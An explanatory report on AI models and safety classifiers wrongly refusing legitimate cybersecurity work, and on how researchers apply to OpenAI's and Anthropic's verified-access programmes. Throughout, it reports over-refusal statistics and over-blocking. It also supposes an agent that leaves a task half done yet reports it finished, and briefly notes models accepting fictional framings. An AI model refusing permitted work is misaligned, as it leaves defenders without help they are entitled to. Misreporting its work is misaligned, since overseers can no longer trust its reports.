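Counting mistaken refusals requires requests that are known to be legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the exercise, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake.

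The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). The combined results were:

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same prompts after removing the statement | 13.7% |
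| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing "attack vocabulary", meaning any of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". This was nearly three times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. A statement of authorisation might mention the competition or say that the student was on the "blue team", the defending side. System hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into, is among the most clearly defensive kinds of security work.

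These refusal rates are probably overestimates. Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched each answer for typical refusal phrases, some of which also occur in helpful answers. The program counted "potentially malicious" as a refusal, though it's a natural way to describe a suspicious file. It also counted "I'm unable to", even in an answer like "I'm unable to log in to your server, but here are the commands to run". These false matches may partly explain the high rates for malware analysis and system hardening.

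Three authors checked 200 answers by hand. The program had flagged 50% of them as refusals, but they counted only 35%, and they agreed with the program on 80% of the answers. The program therefore raised 35 false alarms among the 100 answers it flagged and missed five refusals. It flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers can't have been typical, and there is no simple way to correct the overall rate.

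The comparison between prompts with and without attack vocabulary has a different weakness. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but the students wrote them for different purposes. A student who types "payload" may be asking for something more dangerous than one who wants help with a firewall. A fairer test would swap the words and keep the request the same. The rewriting test that Campbell and colleagues describe instead removed statements of authorisation and kept the attack vocabulary.

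Attack vocabulary also explains few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the eleven words and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, about seven in eight, were for prompts that contained none of the words.

The paper's own analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1.

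A program that checked only whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than a coin flip. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models were therefore reacting to something about the whole request. It may have been a resemblance to harmful requests, as Campbell and colleagues suggest, but the embeddings could also have identified requests that a chatbot can't carry out.

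The result about authorisation is stronger, because Campbell and colleagues compared the same requests with and without a statement of authorisation. The models refused 21.8% of requests with the statement and 13.7% without it. But rewriting the prompts to remove the statement also changed other wording, and the researchers don't describe a control that reworded the prompts but kept the statement. They also report that the models refused 50.0% of prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but the other percentages imply there were only about ten such prompts.

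In one example, a student asked Llama for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. Llama refused, but helped when a rewritten prompt called the event a "cybersecurity challenge". This inconsistency is hard to defend, but the case is difficult because an attacker could use the same program unchanged.

The models of 2024 refused a noticeable share of legitimate requests, and telling them that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals and may have increased them. The study provides much weaker evidence about the classifiers of 2026, because it examined the models' own responses. A block today often comes from a separate program with different training, and the models have changed as well.

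The study's warning about AI agents still applies. A student can rephrase a question that a model refuses, but an agent working alone may respond to a refusal by leaving a hacked server only partly cleaned up and still reporting that it has finished. Switching to an older model after a refusal makes this less likely, but the agent is then less capable.

### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's recent models rarely refuse permitted security work when the classifiers are off. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of 61 dual-use and harmless security prompts, ten times each. The tasks included testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing the results of penetration tests. The model helped in all but about one of the 610 attempts (99.82%). It refused only 89% of a matching set of malicious prompts, so Anthropic has good reason to add classifiers.

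In another Anthropic test, again without the classifiers, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but harmless questions on many subjects. Users still complained of blocks, so a low rate of model refusals is weak evidence of what the finished product is like to use.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom presumably weren't doing security work. If 2% of sessions involved security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the average could still be below 5%.

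In June, the pseudonymous outside tester seconds0 gave Fable 5 fifteen harmless multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including all fifteen on high-school biology but none on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. This is strong evidence of over-blocking in biology. In September, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

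The result for computer security is less informative. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 15%, and exam questions don't resemble requests to reverse-engineer malware.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi cites a drop in how often the classifiers triggered on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult work tasks, from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5. This fits Anthropic's prediction of 85% fewer interventions. At least some of the benchmark is unrelated to hacking (one task is to rebuild a machine part from a drawing), so the 42% rate suggests that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted a lot of ordinary work.

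Anthropic has also measured false positives on defensive work more directly. For both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, it sampled security-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the sessions devoted purely to defensive work, such as patching a known flaw or containing a break-in, and Anthropic measured how many of these each model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

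Real sessions are a better test than exam questions, but the sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on Claude or never tried it for security work. Anthropic also used a language model to judge what counted as defensive, with no way to establish who the users were. Joana's exploit request, for example, probably wouldn't count as purely defensive, so blocking it would not appear as an error. Blocking the researcher with the infusion pump wouldn't either, because Anthropic's separate test of vulnerability finding classifies searches of compiled programs as something to stop.

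OpenAI says it expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but like Anthropic's 5%, that is a share of traffic that includes far more than security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gave no number.

Researchers could run a better study by sending the students' prompts to the current public products with their classifiers on and having security professionals read the answers. This would give them a false-positive rate for requests that an organiser really had authorised, at least for the sort of work students do in a competition.

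### Why explaining the purpose doesn't help

Campbell and colleagues suspect that models distrust claims of authorisation because attackers make them too. Developers want some of this distrust, since anyone can claim to be on the blue team. In September, Anthropic faulted Mythos 5.1 for accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Opus 5 had a related weakness and was more likely to produce harmful material if the user called it a mock-up or part of a story.

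Anthropic agrees that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and with whose permission. It concludes that evidence of both has to come from outside the conversation, and expects to keep blocking high-risk requests on Fable 5 until it can limit them to "known good actors". OpenAI likewise relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations for Daybreak.

Account verification partly meets the request from Campbell and colleagues that models take authorisation into account. They point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable, and a verified account leaves a record that a sentence in a prompt doesn't. But verification helps only if the developer also changes how the model treats verified users, which OpenAI had barely done for advanced requests in the Blue tier.

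Verification also can't show what someone will do with an exploit. The developers assume that people who have given their real names are less likely to misuse one, and easier to find if they do. Even if Joana wrote a page about the hospitals that depend on her library, the classifier could not verify it.

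## How individual researchers apply for fewer restrictions

A classifier can't check what Joana types about herself, so OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) let her prove who she is outside the conversation. Both are for research with a model. She can apply only for the lowest tier of each programme. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest security model, while OpenAI's doesn't reduce the restrictions on its newest models.

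### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI started Daybreak, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, and said both were available to approved individuals. By November it was accepting individual applications only for Blue. OpenAI now says that some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but doesn't explain how they got it.

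To apply for Blue, Joana has to do the following in order:

1. Pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces her password with at least two safer ways of signing in. One of them has to be a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in.
3. Save her recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Pass an identity check, which also confirms that she is at least 18.
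5. Register the physical key a second time, for Daybreak itself.
6. Check whether OpenAI has approved her.

An individual researcher pays for the plan and the key before OpenAI checks her identity, and finishing every step doesn't guarantee approval. The cost would be negligible for a large company, but a freelancer might hesitate to spend the money without knowing whether she'll be approved.

OpenAI introduced the hardware-key requirement in stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required Advanced Account Security from 1 June, but only for individuals using the most permissive models. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reports that individual members then had until 1 September to add a hardware key or return to default access. OpenAI was still giving that date in August, and on 1 September Yubico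 (2026), which makes such keys, announced that the requirement had taken effect. However, OpenAI's later guidance gave existing members until 1 October.

Requiring a physical key protects approved accounts from thieves. Criminals already trade stolen accounts, and an account that can get help with malware is worth more than most. They can trick someone into revealing a password but can't copy the secret stored on the key. However, OpenAI can't judge the owner's intentions from the key.

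OpenAI accepts only keys with current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for secure sign-in, and names two models it won't accept, the TrustKey T110 and T120. It also doesn't accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager. Yubico sells OpenAI's users a discounted pair of keys, and in September it extended the offer to ten more countries, including Egypt and Mexico. Some disabled applicants may find it harder to use the key or pass the identity check than to buy the key.

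People whose employer or university manages their ChatGPT account can't turn on Advanced Account Security for that account, so they have to apply from a personal account or persuade the institution to apply.

OpenAI's guidance doesn't list the regions where Daybreak is unavailable, so Joana can't check whether Portugal is excluded before she buys the key. Mitchell reports that in July OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". OpenAI won't approve the account of a researcher in an excluded region, however good the evidence of her work is.

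Approval also lasts only as long as the account meets the rules. If Joana turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her only qualifying key, she loses Blue and has to repeat the identity check. In the August forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, some members described losing access without changing anything.

### What Blue access changes

In May OpenAI used React2Shell, the web flaw from December 2025, to demonstrate the effect of approval. A user asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit and a document explaining it. Without approval, the user got either a warning or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks the installed software version. With approval, the model built a small vulnerable server and wrote an exploit for it.

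The user then asked GPT-5.5 to try the exploit on a live target, and it refused, even with approval. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, broke into the test machine and reported the machine's operating system.

Joana needs something close to the first request, an exploit that she would run only on her own computer. It's unclear whether she would get it today. OpenAI now lists "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Red, but its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, which advises most companies to start with Blue, still suggests the React2Shell request as a way to check that access works. It adds that success isn't guaranteed. React2Shell is also public and patched, whereas nobody has fixed the flaw in Joana's library, so a cautious model has more reason to refuse her.

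Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models, they get the same safeguards as someone who never applied. Red members get fewer refusals on all nine models.

Joana can use Blue in ChatGPT, in Codex, or through the API, which lets her own software send requests to the model. In the Codex app, the Daybreak setting is off by default, so she has to turn it on before she sends a request. If she forgets, she may mistake an ordinary block for a limit of the Blue tier.

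### Applying to Anthropic

Until October the CVP had one level of access, which covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced it with three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
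- **Specialized Access** is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and allows up to 25 people per organisation.

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions only "vetted organizations", but the programme's detailed rules include the model in Defense Access and explain how people on individual plans pay for it. An approved freelancer can therefore use the same model as a large company, though with more of its safeguards on, which is an improvement on April.

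Individual researchers apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal. They need a paid plan and a physical, government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Applicants also describe their security work. They can't edit or withdraw the application after submitting it.

Anthropic says it can review an application faster if the evidence comes from sources it can check independently. A public bug bounty profile helps, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Researchers have less to link to if they are new to the field or have worked mainly on private bounties, where companies often forbid researchers to discuss what they found.

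In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and it has since shortened the target for Defense Access to two days. If Anthropic turns Joana down, she can reapply seven days later. OpenAI gives no target, and applicants it rejects can try again only if the system offers another attempt.

Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from a phone. From 15 December 2026 this second method must resist phishing, though the rules don't specifically require a hardware key. From the same date members can't use API keys, the passwords that let a program reach the model, so independent researchers who have built their own tools will have to change how those tools sign in.

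The rules on bug bounties favour Joana. Anthropic distinguishes "internal use" (work on the applicant's own systems) from "external use" (work for customers). It counts bug bounty research as internal as long as the researcher works independently and follows the bounty programme's rules. It treats coordinated disclosure the same way. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells maintainers about a flaw privately so that they can fix it before it becomes public.

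Freelancers who work for clients are worse off. They need a separate approval for external use, and the form has fields for the name and title of a company officer. Individuals also can't join the tier that covers penetration testing, which many clients pay for. OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret. They let members test other people's systems with explicit permission, but the guide for companies rules out "externally offered security services".

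Anthropic also requires CVP members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, its staff must be able to review exchanges that an automated system has flagged. Joana's exchanges would include details of an unpatched flaw, and she would have to trust Anthropic to keep them safe. Some organisations have an exemption, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but neither option is open to individuals. Joining Daybreak doesn't change how OpenAI handles a member's data.

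### Both programmes for a person with no employer

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Tier she can join | Blue | Defense Access |
| Tiers she **cannot** reach | Red, apart from unexplained exceptions | Red Team Access, Specialized Access |
| Paid plan | Required | Required; Mythos costs extra on the Pro plan |
| Identity check | Required; minimum age 18 | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
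| Hardware security key | Required | Not specifically required |
| Regions | Some excluded, not named | No list of excluded regions |
| Time to a decision | No target | Target of two days |
| Trying again | Only if OpenAI offers another attempt | After seven days |
| Newest models with fewer blocks | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Mythos 5.2 |
| Data retention | Existing settings stay | Required |
| Bug bounties | Only on systems she owns, runs or has permission to test | Allowed within the bounty's rules |

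Anthropic may still turn people away because of where they are. In October it said it considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It didn't say which countries concern it, or whether it judges individuals the same way.

For Joana, Anthropic's programme looks better on nearly every row except data retention. She can also apply to both.

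### Reaching a higher tier through a company

In theory, Joana might qualify for Red Team Access if she founded a company and reported the next flaw she finds in its name. Anthropic asks a testing firm for one proof in the firm's own name, and a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, is enough.

A small firm without such a credit or a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates in offensive security, so a one-person firm like Joana's can't use this route. Every firm also has to attest that it controls its staff's devices and outgoing network traffic, and that it runs background checks on staff. Anthropic warns that having the right documents doesn't guarantee approval.

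To apply to OpenAI, a company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, checks that the business is genuine. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides whether the company qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Red members must also enforce single sign-on, a central login that they control.

There are good reasons to prefer organisations, since a company has contracts and a reputation to lose, and a colleague may notice if one of its testers starts attacking strangers. Neither reason applies well to a one-person company, because the applicant is still one individual. An experienced bug hunter with twenty CVE credits has given Anthropic far more evidence than a new firm with one, yet only the firm can apply. If Anthropic accepted a personal record of CVE credits as evidence for the middle tier, it would more directly test what it presumably cares about.

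### What remains blocked after approval

Approved researchers still can't do everything. Anthropic prohibits the following in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- anything the user says is for a malicious purpose

Few defenders will need these, although engineers who protect websites sometimes run denial-of-service attacks on their own servers. Joana is more likely to run into Defense Access's limit on exploit development.

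OpenAI said in May that, even for users with trusted access, its safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment, techniques for hiding or staying on a hacked computer, and attacks on other people's systems.

Blue is supposed to remove OpenAI's system-level checks, but the company warns in its troubleshooting guide that the system may still stop an approved member's request, for example because it is "too ambiguous to safely complete". A member who thinks a block is wrong can send support the exact message and a short description of the task.

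CVP approval doesn't relax safeguards on other subjects. A researcher who studies attacks on laboratory equipment could get help with malware but still have requests blocked by the biology classifiers.

### Google's programme and access for biomedical researchers

Google has a comparable programme for organisations but describes no way for individuals to apply. In July 2026 it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds vulnerabilities and writes patches. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that governments and trusted partners got access first, and that Google published no selection criteria.

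Google's Fairwind Program now gives partners access to its security models. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the partners as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organisation applies through its Google Cloud contact, and Google reviews its security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may reverse-engineer software and analyse malware for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use the models. A university might be accepted, but Joana has no organisation to apply through.

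Biomedical researchers have had a similar problem with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published in August, explains that the company's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Researchers in biology and chemistry therefore had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life-sciences professionals access to Mythos, and had begun to enrol participants.

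Vetted organisations can now get Mythos 5.2 for life-sciences research through Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic doesn't describe an equivalent of Defense Access for biologists without an institution. The CVP wouldn't help them because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

### Why error rates depend on who applies

Any check on applicants will admit some attackers and reject some honest people. Its error rates alone aren't enough to judge whether it works well.

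In the example, 10,000 people apply, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. Malicious applicants make up 1% of the total in the first column and 10% in the second.

| | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who apply | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attackers rejected | 90 | 900 |
| Attackers admitted | 10 | 100 |
| Honest people who apply | 9,900 | 9,000 |
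| Honest people rejected | 495 | 450 |
| All rejections | 585 | 1,350 |
| Honest share of rejections | 85% | 33% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. In the first, honest applicants outnumber attackers by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is a large group, and the check rejects more than five honest applicants for every attacker it stops. In the second, it rejects one honest applicant for every two attackers it stops.

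The last row follows from a formula. If *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, the honest share of rejections is:

0.05(1 − *p*) ÷ [0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*]

This equals one half when *p* is about 5.3%. If a smaller share of applicants is malicious, most of the people this check rejects are honest.

The overall rejection rate can also mislead. An honest applicant has the same 5% chance of rejection in both cases, but the second programme looks harsher because its overall rate is 13.5%, compared with 5.9% in the first. A rejection is much more likely to be a mistake in the first programme.

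Letting people reapply could help a lot if the check's mistakes are random. In that case, a second attempt by everyone in the first column would cut the number of honest people left out from 495 to about 25, while letting in nine more attackers. But many of the mistakes probably aren't random. A researcher with no public record will still have none a week later, and an attacker can come back with a better forgery.

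Developers also have to consider what the admitted attackers could do. Ten attackers with Red Team Access could do much more harm than ten with Defense Access, who would still face blocks on exploit development and leave Anthropic a record of what they typed and whose ID they used. So it makes sense to check applicants for the lowest tier less strictly, and Anthropic appears to do this, given its different targets of two days and two weeks.

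### Published numbers

Nobody outside the two companies can fill in that table with real figures. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, but that figure doesn't show how many it turned down. Its figure for individuals, "thousands of defenders", doesn't separate independent researchers from employees.

OpenAI has not published how many people applied or how many it rejected. Anthropic has not even published how many CVP members it has approved. It says only that high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks.

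If both companies published the number of applications, approvals and rejections for each tier, outsiders could see whether individuals are rejected more often than organisations. They wouldn't know how many rejected applicants were honest, and the companies may not know either. A company could estimate this by taking a random sample of rejected applicants, asking them for more evidence, and having a person review each case again.

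## What researchers are told when access is refused or withdrawn

A company can recheck a sample of its rejections only if it recorded the reason for each one. A denial record is anything written down when a developer blocks a request, turns down an application, withdraws an approval or closes an account. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently keep such records, but researchers see only a small part of them and the public sees almost nothing. Most known cases involve people who use a model for security work rather than people who test the model itself.

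| Type of denial | What the researcher sees | What the developer keeps | Reason given | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | An error or warning | A request ID and usually the exchange | The general subject | Staff, if the researcher reports it |
| Failed application | OpenAI: a message on a web page. Anthropic: an email | The application and the result of the identity check | OpenAI: none. Anthropic: doesn't promise one | Nobody in OpenAI's support team. Both may allow a new application |
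| Withdrawn approval | An email, or a page that has reset itself | The account's verification status | Sometimes, such as a lapsed plan | Usually only a new application |
| Closed account | An email or a notice at login | Account data and any appeal | General grounds | Staff who handle appeals |

### Blocked requests

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request that was blocked in April. Helton, a security researcher, had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. Instead of an answer, Helton got an error message that cited Anthropic's Usage Policy, gave "violative cyber content" as the trigger, and linked to the application form for the CVP.

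Helton could learn from this that the problem was security, but not which part of the request had caused it. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user posted a similar error and asked "Why?". The reply was that the trigger could be anywhere in the conversation or codebase, so a user might keep rewriting the question when the problem is an old file.

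Cursor's staff could not change Anthropic's decision, because Cursor only passes requests on. Another Cursor user, who builds security software, found that most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 were blocked with a suggestion to try "a less sensitive prompt". In the thread *Cyber blocks*, the user says they asked Anthropic for verified access, were referred back to Cursor, and found no way to apply there. Cursor replied that it was working on this and would serve enterprise customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications from users of tools like Cursor if the tool's maker supplies an enrolment link.

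Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models get the error code `cyber_policy` when OpenAI has suspended their access to a model. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store also get this code when OpenAI blocks a single request, so they can't tell from the code alone whether they can carry on with the next request or must wait for up to seven days.

An OpenAI customer who thinks a suspension is wrong can ask support to end it early. OpenAI says it uses human review and warnings before suspending a single user of a customer's software. It doesn't mention either step before suspending a whole organisation, though it reviews the activity while access is limited.

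When someone reports a block, OpenAI asks for the request ID and the time. The ID presumably lets staff find the exchange in the company's logs. If OpenAI doesn't store the customer's data, staff may have little to look at beyond what the customer sends.

Anthropic gives approved members more information. Its email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one recipient published in September, identifies the approved account and includes a reference number. It gives examples of what the approval unlocks, including bug bounty work, and lists some things that stay blocked, such as ransomware development. A member who still gets blocked is supposed to check the account, decide whether the activity is prohibited, and then fill in a form for suspected false positives. Anthropic promises to review the specific block.

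For the second of those steps, members have to work out which category a refusal falls under, though Anthropic's system may already have identified it. Under the July rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an ordinary CVP application could unlock high-risk dual uses but not prohibited ones. The messages that Helton and the Cursor users quoted didn't identify the category. If Joana's message did, she would know whether it was worth applying.

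### Failed applications

People whose applications to OpenAI's Daybreak programme fail often report the same message: "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." Applicants can't tell from this which reason applies, so they don't know whether to try again with a better passport photograph, which could fix a failed identity check but not an ineligible account.

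In the message, OpenAI also tells applicants to contact support if they suspect a mistake, but its support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the thread by the applicant Anthropic had accepted instantly, an OpenAI representative said the programme did not allow retries or appeals. OpenAI has since allowed another attempt in some cases.

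Applicants have had to guess why they were refused. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user wrote that OpenAI automatically rejects new accounts, but OpenAI's troubleshooting guide doesn't mention such a rule. Another user, a Russian citizen born in Estonia, had bought a €94 security key and then tried to verify an Estonian residence permit. They photographed it in daylight and indoors, against several backgrounds, and got the message "Couldn't verify photos" each time. That was a specific reason, but they still couldn't tell whether the identity check accepts that kind of permit.

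OpenAI seems to record more about why an application failed than it tells the applicant. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported finding separate results for each check. Individual eligibility and the paid plan had passed, but identity verification had failed. A later attempt stopped at another stage, a "precheck". If this account is accurate, OpenAI could tell applicants which stage they failed without collecting new information.

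Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information. Applicants can check their status online and download the application as a PDF with the terms they accepted, so those who are rejected have a record of what they submitted. Persona, the identity-verification firm, holds the photo ID and selfie, which Anthropic can view through Persona's system when needed, for example to review an appeal.

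Anthropic doesn't promise rejected applicants an individual reason. In October, Anthropic published five general reasons why an organisation might not get access:

- Its main business isn't defence.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- Its legal environment creates a risk that someone could divert the access or force the organisation to hand it over.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
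- It doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

By December the list was no longer on the page. Anthropic now advises rejected applicants to check that they used the right account and chose the right type of verification, business or individual, and to reapply if they have stronger evidence. That could help Joana if she had picked the wrong option on a form, but if Anthropic had rejected her because her evidence was weak, she would still have to guess which part to improve.

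### The August 2026 withdrawals

OpenAI sometimes gives a clear reason for withdrawing access. One user reported an email dated 7 July 2026 that gave a lapsed paid plan as the only reason and invited them to reapply after renewing. They renewed and submitted the same identity documents, but the new application failed with the usual message.

In August, a group of approved members lost access without any such explanation. On 19 August, several wrote on OpenAI's forum that their Blue access had disappeared. One had received it on 11 August, another had used it for one day, and a third had been a member for more than a month. These are the users' own reports, but they agree on the main points. Several had received no email, and the programme's page showed them "Start verification", as if they had never applied.

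One member who tried to open old chats in Codex got an error message that the Daybreak model was "not supported". A reader could reasonably have taken this for a software fault.

At first, support couldn't tell members much. One member described exchanging more than 20 messages with OpenAI's AI support and, on its advice, turning on extra account security and verifying again. In the end, support couldn't change the member's status or tell them what it was.

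OpenAI then posted a statement in the thread, blaming a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users" and saying it had emailed them instructions for verifying again. Five researchers also told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary by the market-analysis service SentiSense. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end". News came out the same week that OpenAI had paused some model training over security concerns, but SentiSense found that the evidence pointed to two separate decisions.

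Some members who followed the instructions ended up worse off. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), someone who had been a member for more than a month wrote that support confirmed the technical issue and told them to reapply. They did, and OpenAI found them ineligible. Support then called this a "definitive eligibility result" and said it could not restore the earlier approval. Another member wrote that after three failed attempts, the site no longer let them start the process.

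OpenAI's statements leave it unclear why members lost access. On the forum, it wrote that their access was "no longer active" because of a technical issue, which sounds as if a fault switched the access off. But in its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI wrote that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access". That suggests the fault was in the original approvals and that OpenAI deliberately withdrew them.

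There are at least three possible reasons why some members then failed:

- The fault had approved people who never qualified, and the second check was right.
- The second check was broken, as several members believed.
- The requirements had changed since the first approval. OpenAI reviews these applications under its "current eligibility requirements".

A member can do nothing in the first case, should wait for a repair in the second, and might only need to buy a security key in the third. The message they received fits all three. OpenAI also hasn't published how many people lost access or how many regained it. The forum posts can't supply these numbers, because members who got their access back quickly had little reason to post.

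### Closed accounts

Unlike rejected Daybreak applicants, researchers can appeal when a developer closes their account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. Banned users have to log in to the closed account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's staff then look into why the company disabled the account.

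Banned users can also export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Joana's only notes on the hospital library were in her conversations with Claude, she might lose them when she needed them to show what she had been doing.

If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, its members see this when they log in and can request a review.

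OpenAI may warn users before closing an account. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons for a warning and explains how to appeal through a link in the warning email, or through a public form for people who can't open the email. One reason is trying to get round safety filters. Researchers who test the models themselves often have to do this, so some want a safe harbour.

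Neither company promises in its guidance to tell users which conversation led to a warning or account closure, so an incident responder with 300 conversations about malware might have to justify all of them.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table compares the figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with those in Anthropic (2025). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

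| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 10.6% |

Appeals succeeded much more often in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them.

The 42,000 successful appeals are roughly a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. If everyone who didn't appeal had as good a case, the total would be about 1.2 million (10.6% of 11.4 million). The real number is probably much closer to the minimum, since someone who opens thousands of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal. But Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason, so it's unclear how many of these accounts belonged to security researchers.

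OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, and links to reports that OpenAI publishes under EU law. Neither company publishes how many security requests it blocks or how many approvals it withdraws.

### Statements of reasons under EU law

The EU already requires many online services to explain similar decisions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service restricts a user because that information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The duty covers closed accounts as well as deleted posts.

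Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a glossary entry from a company that sells moderation software, picks out two essentials: the ground for the decision and the ways to contest it. Article 17 itself goes further. A statement has to include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a complaint from someone else
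- whether the service used automated tools to find the material or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the material breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision, including through the service's complaints system, an out-of-court body or the courts

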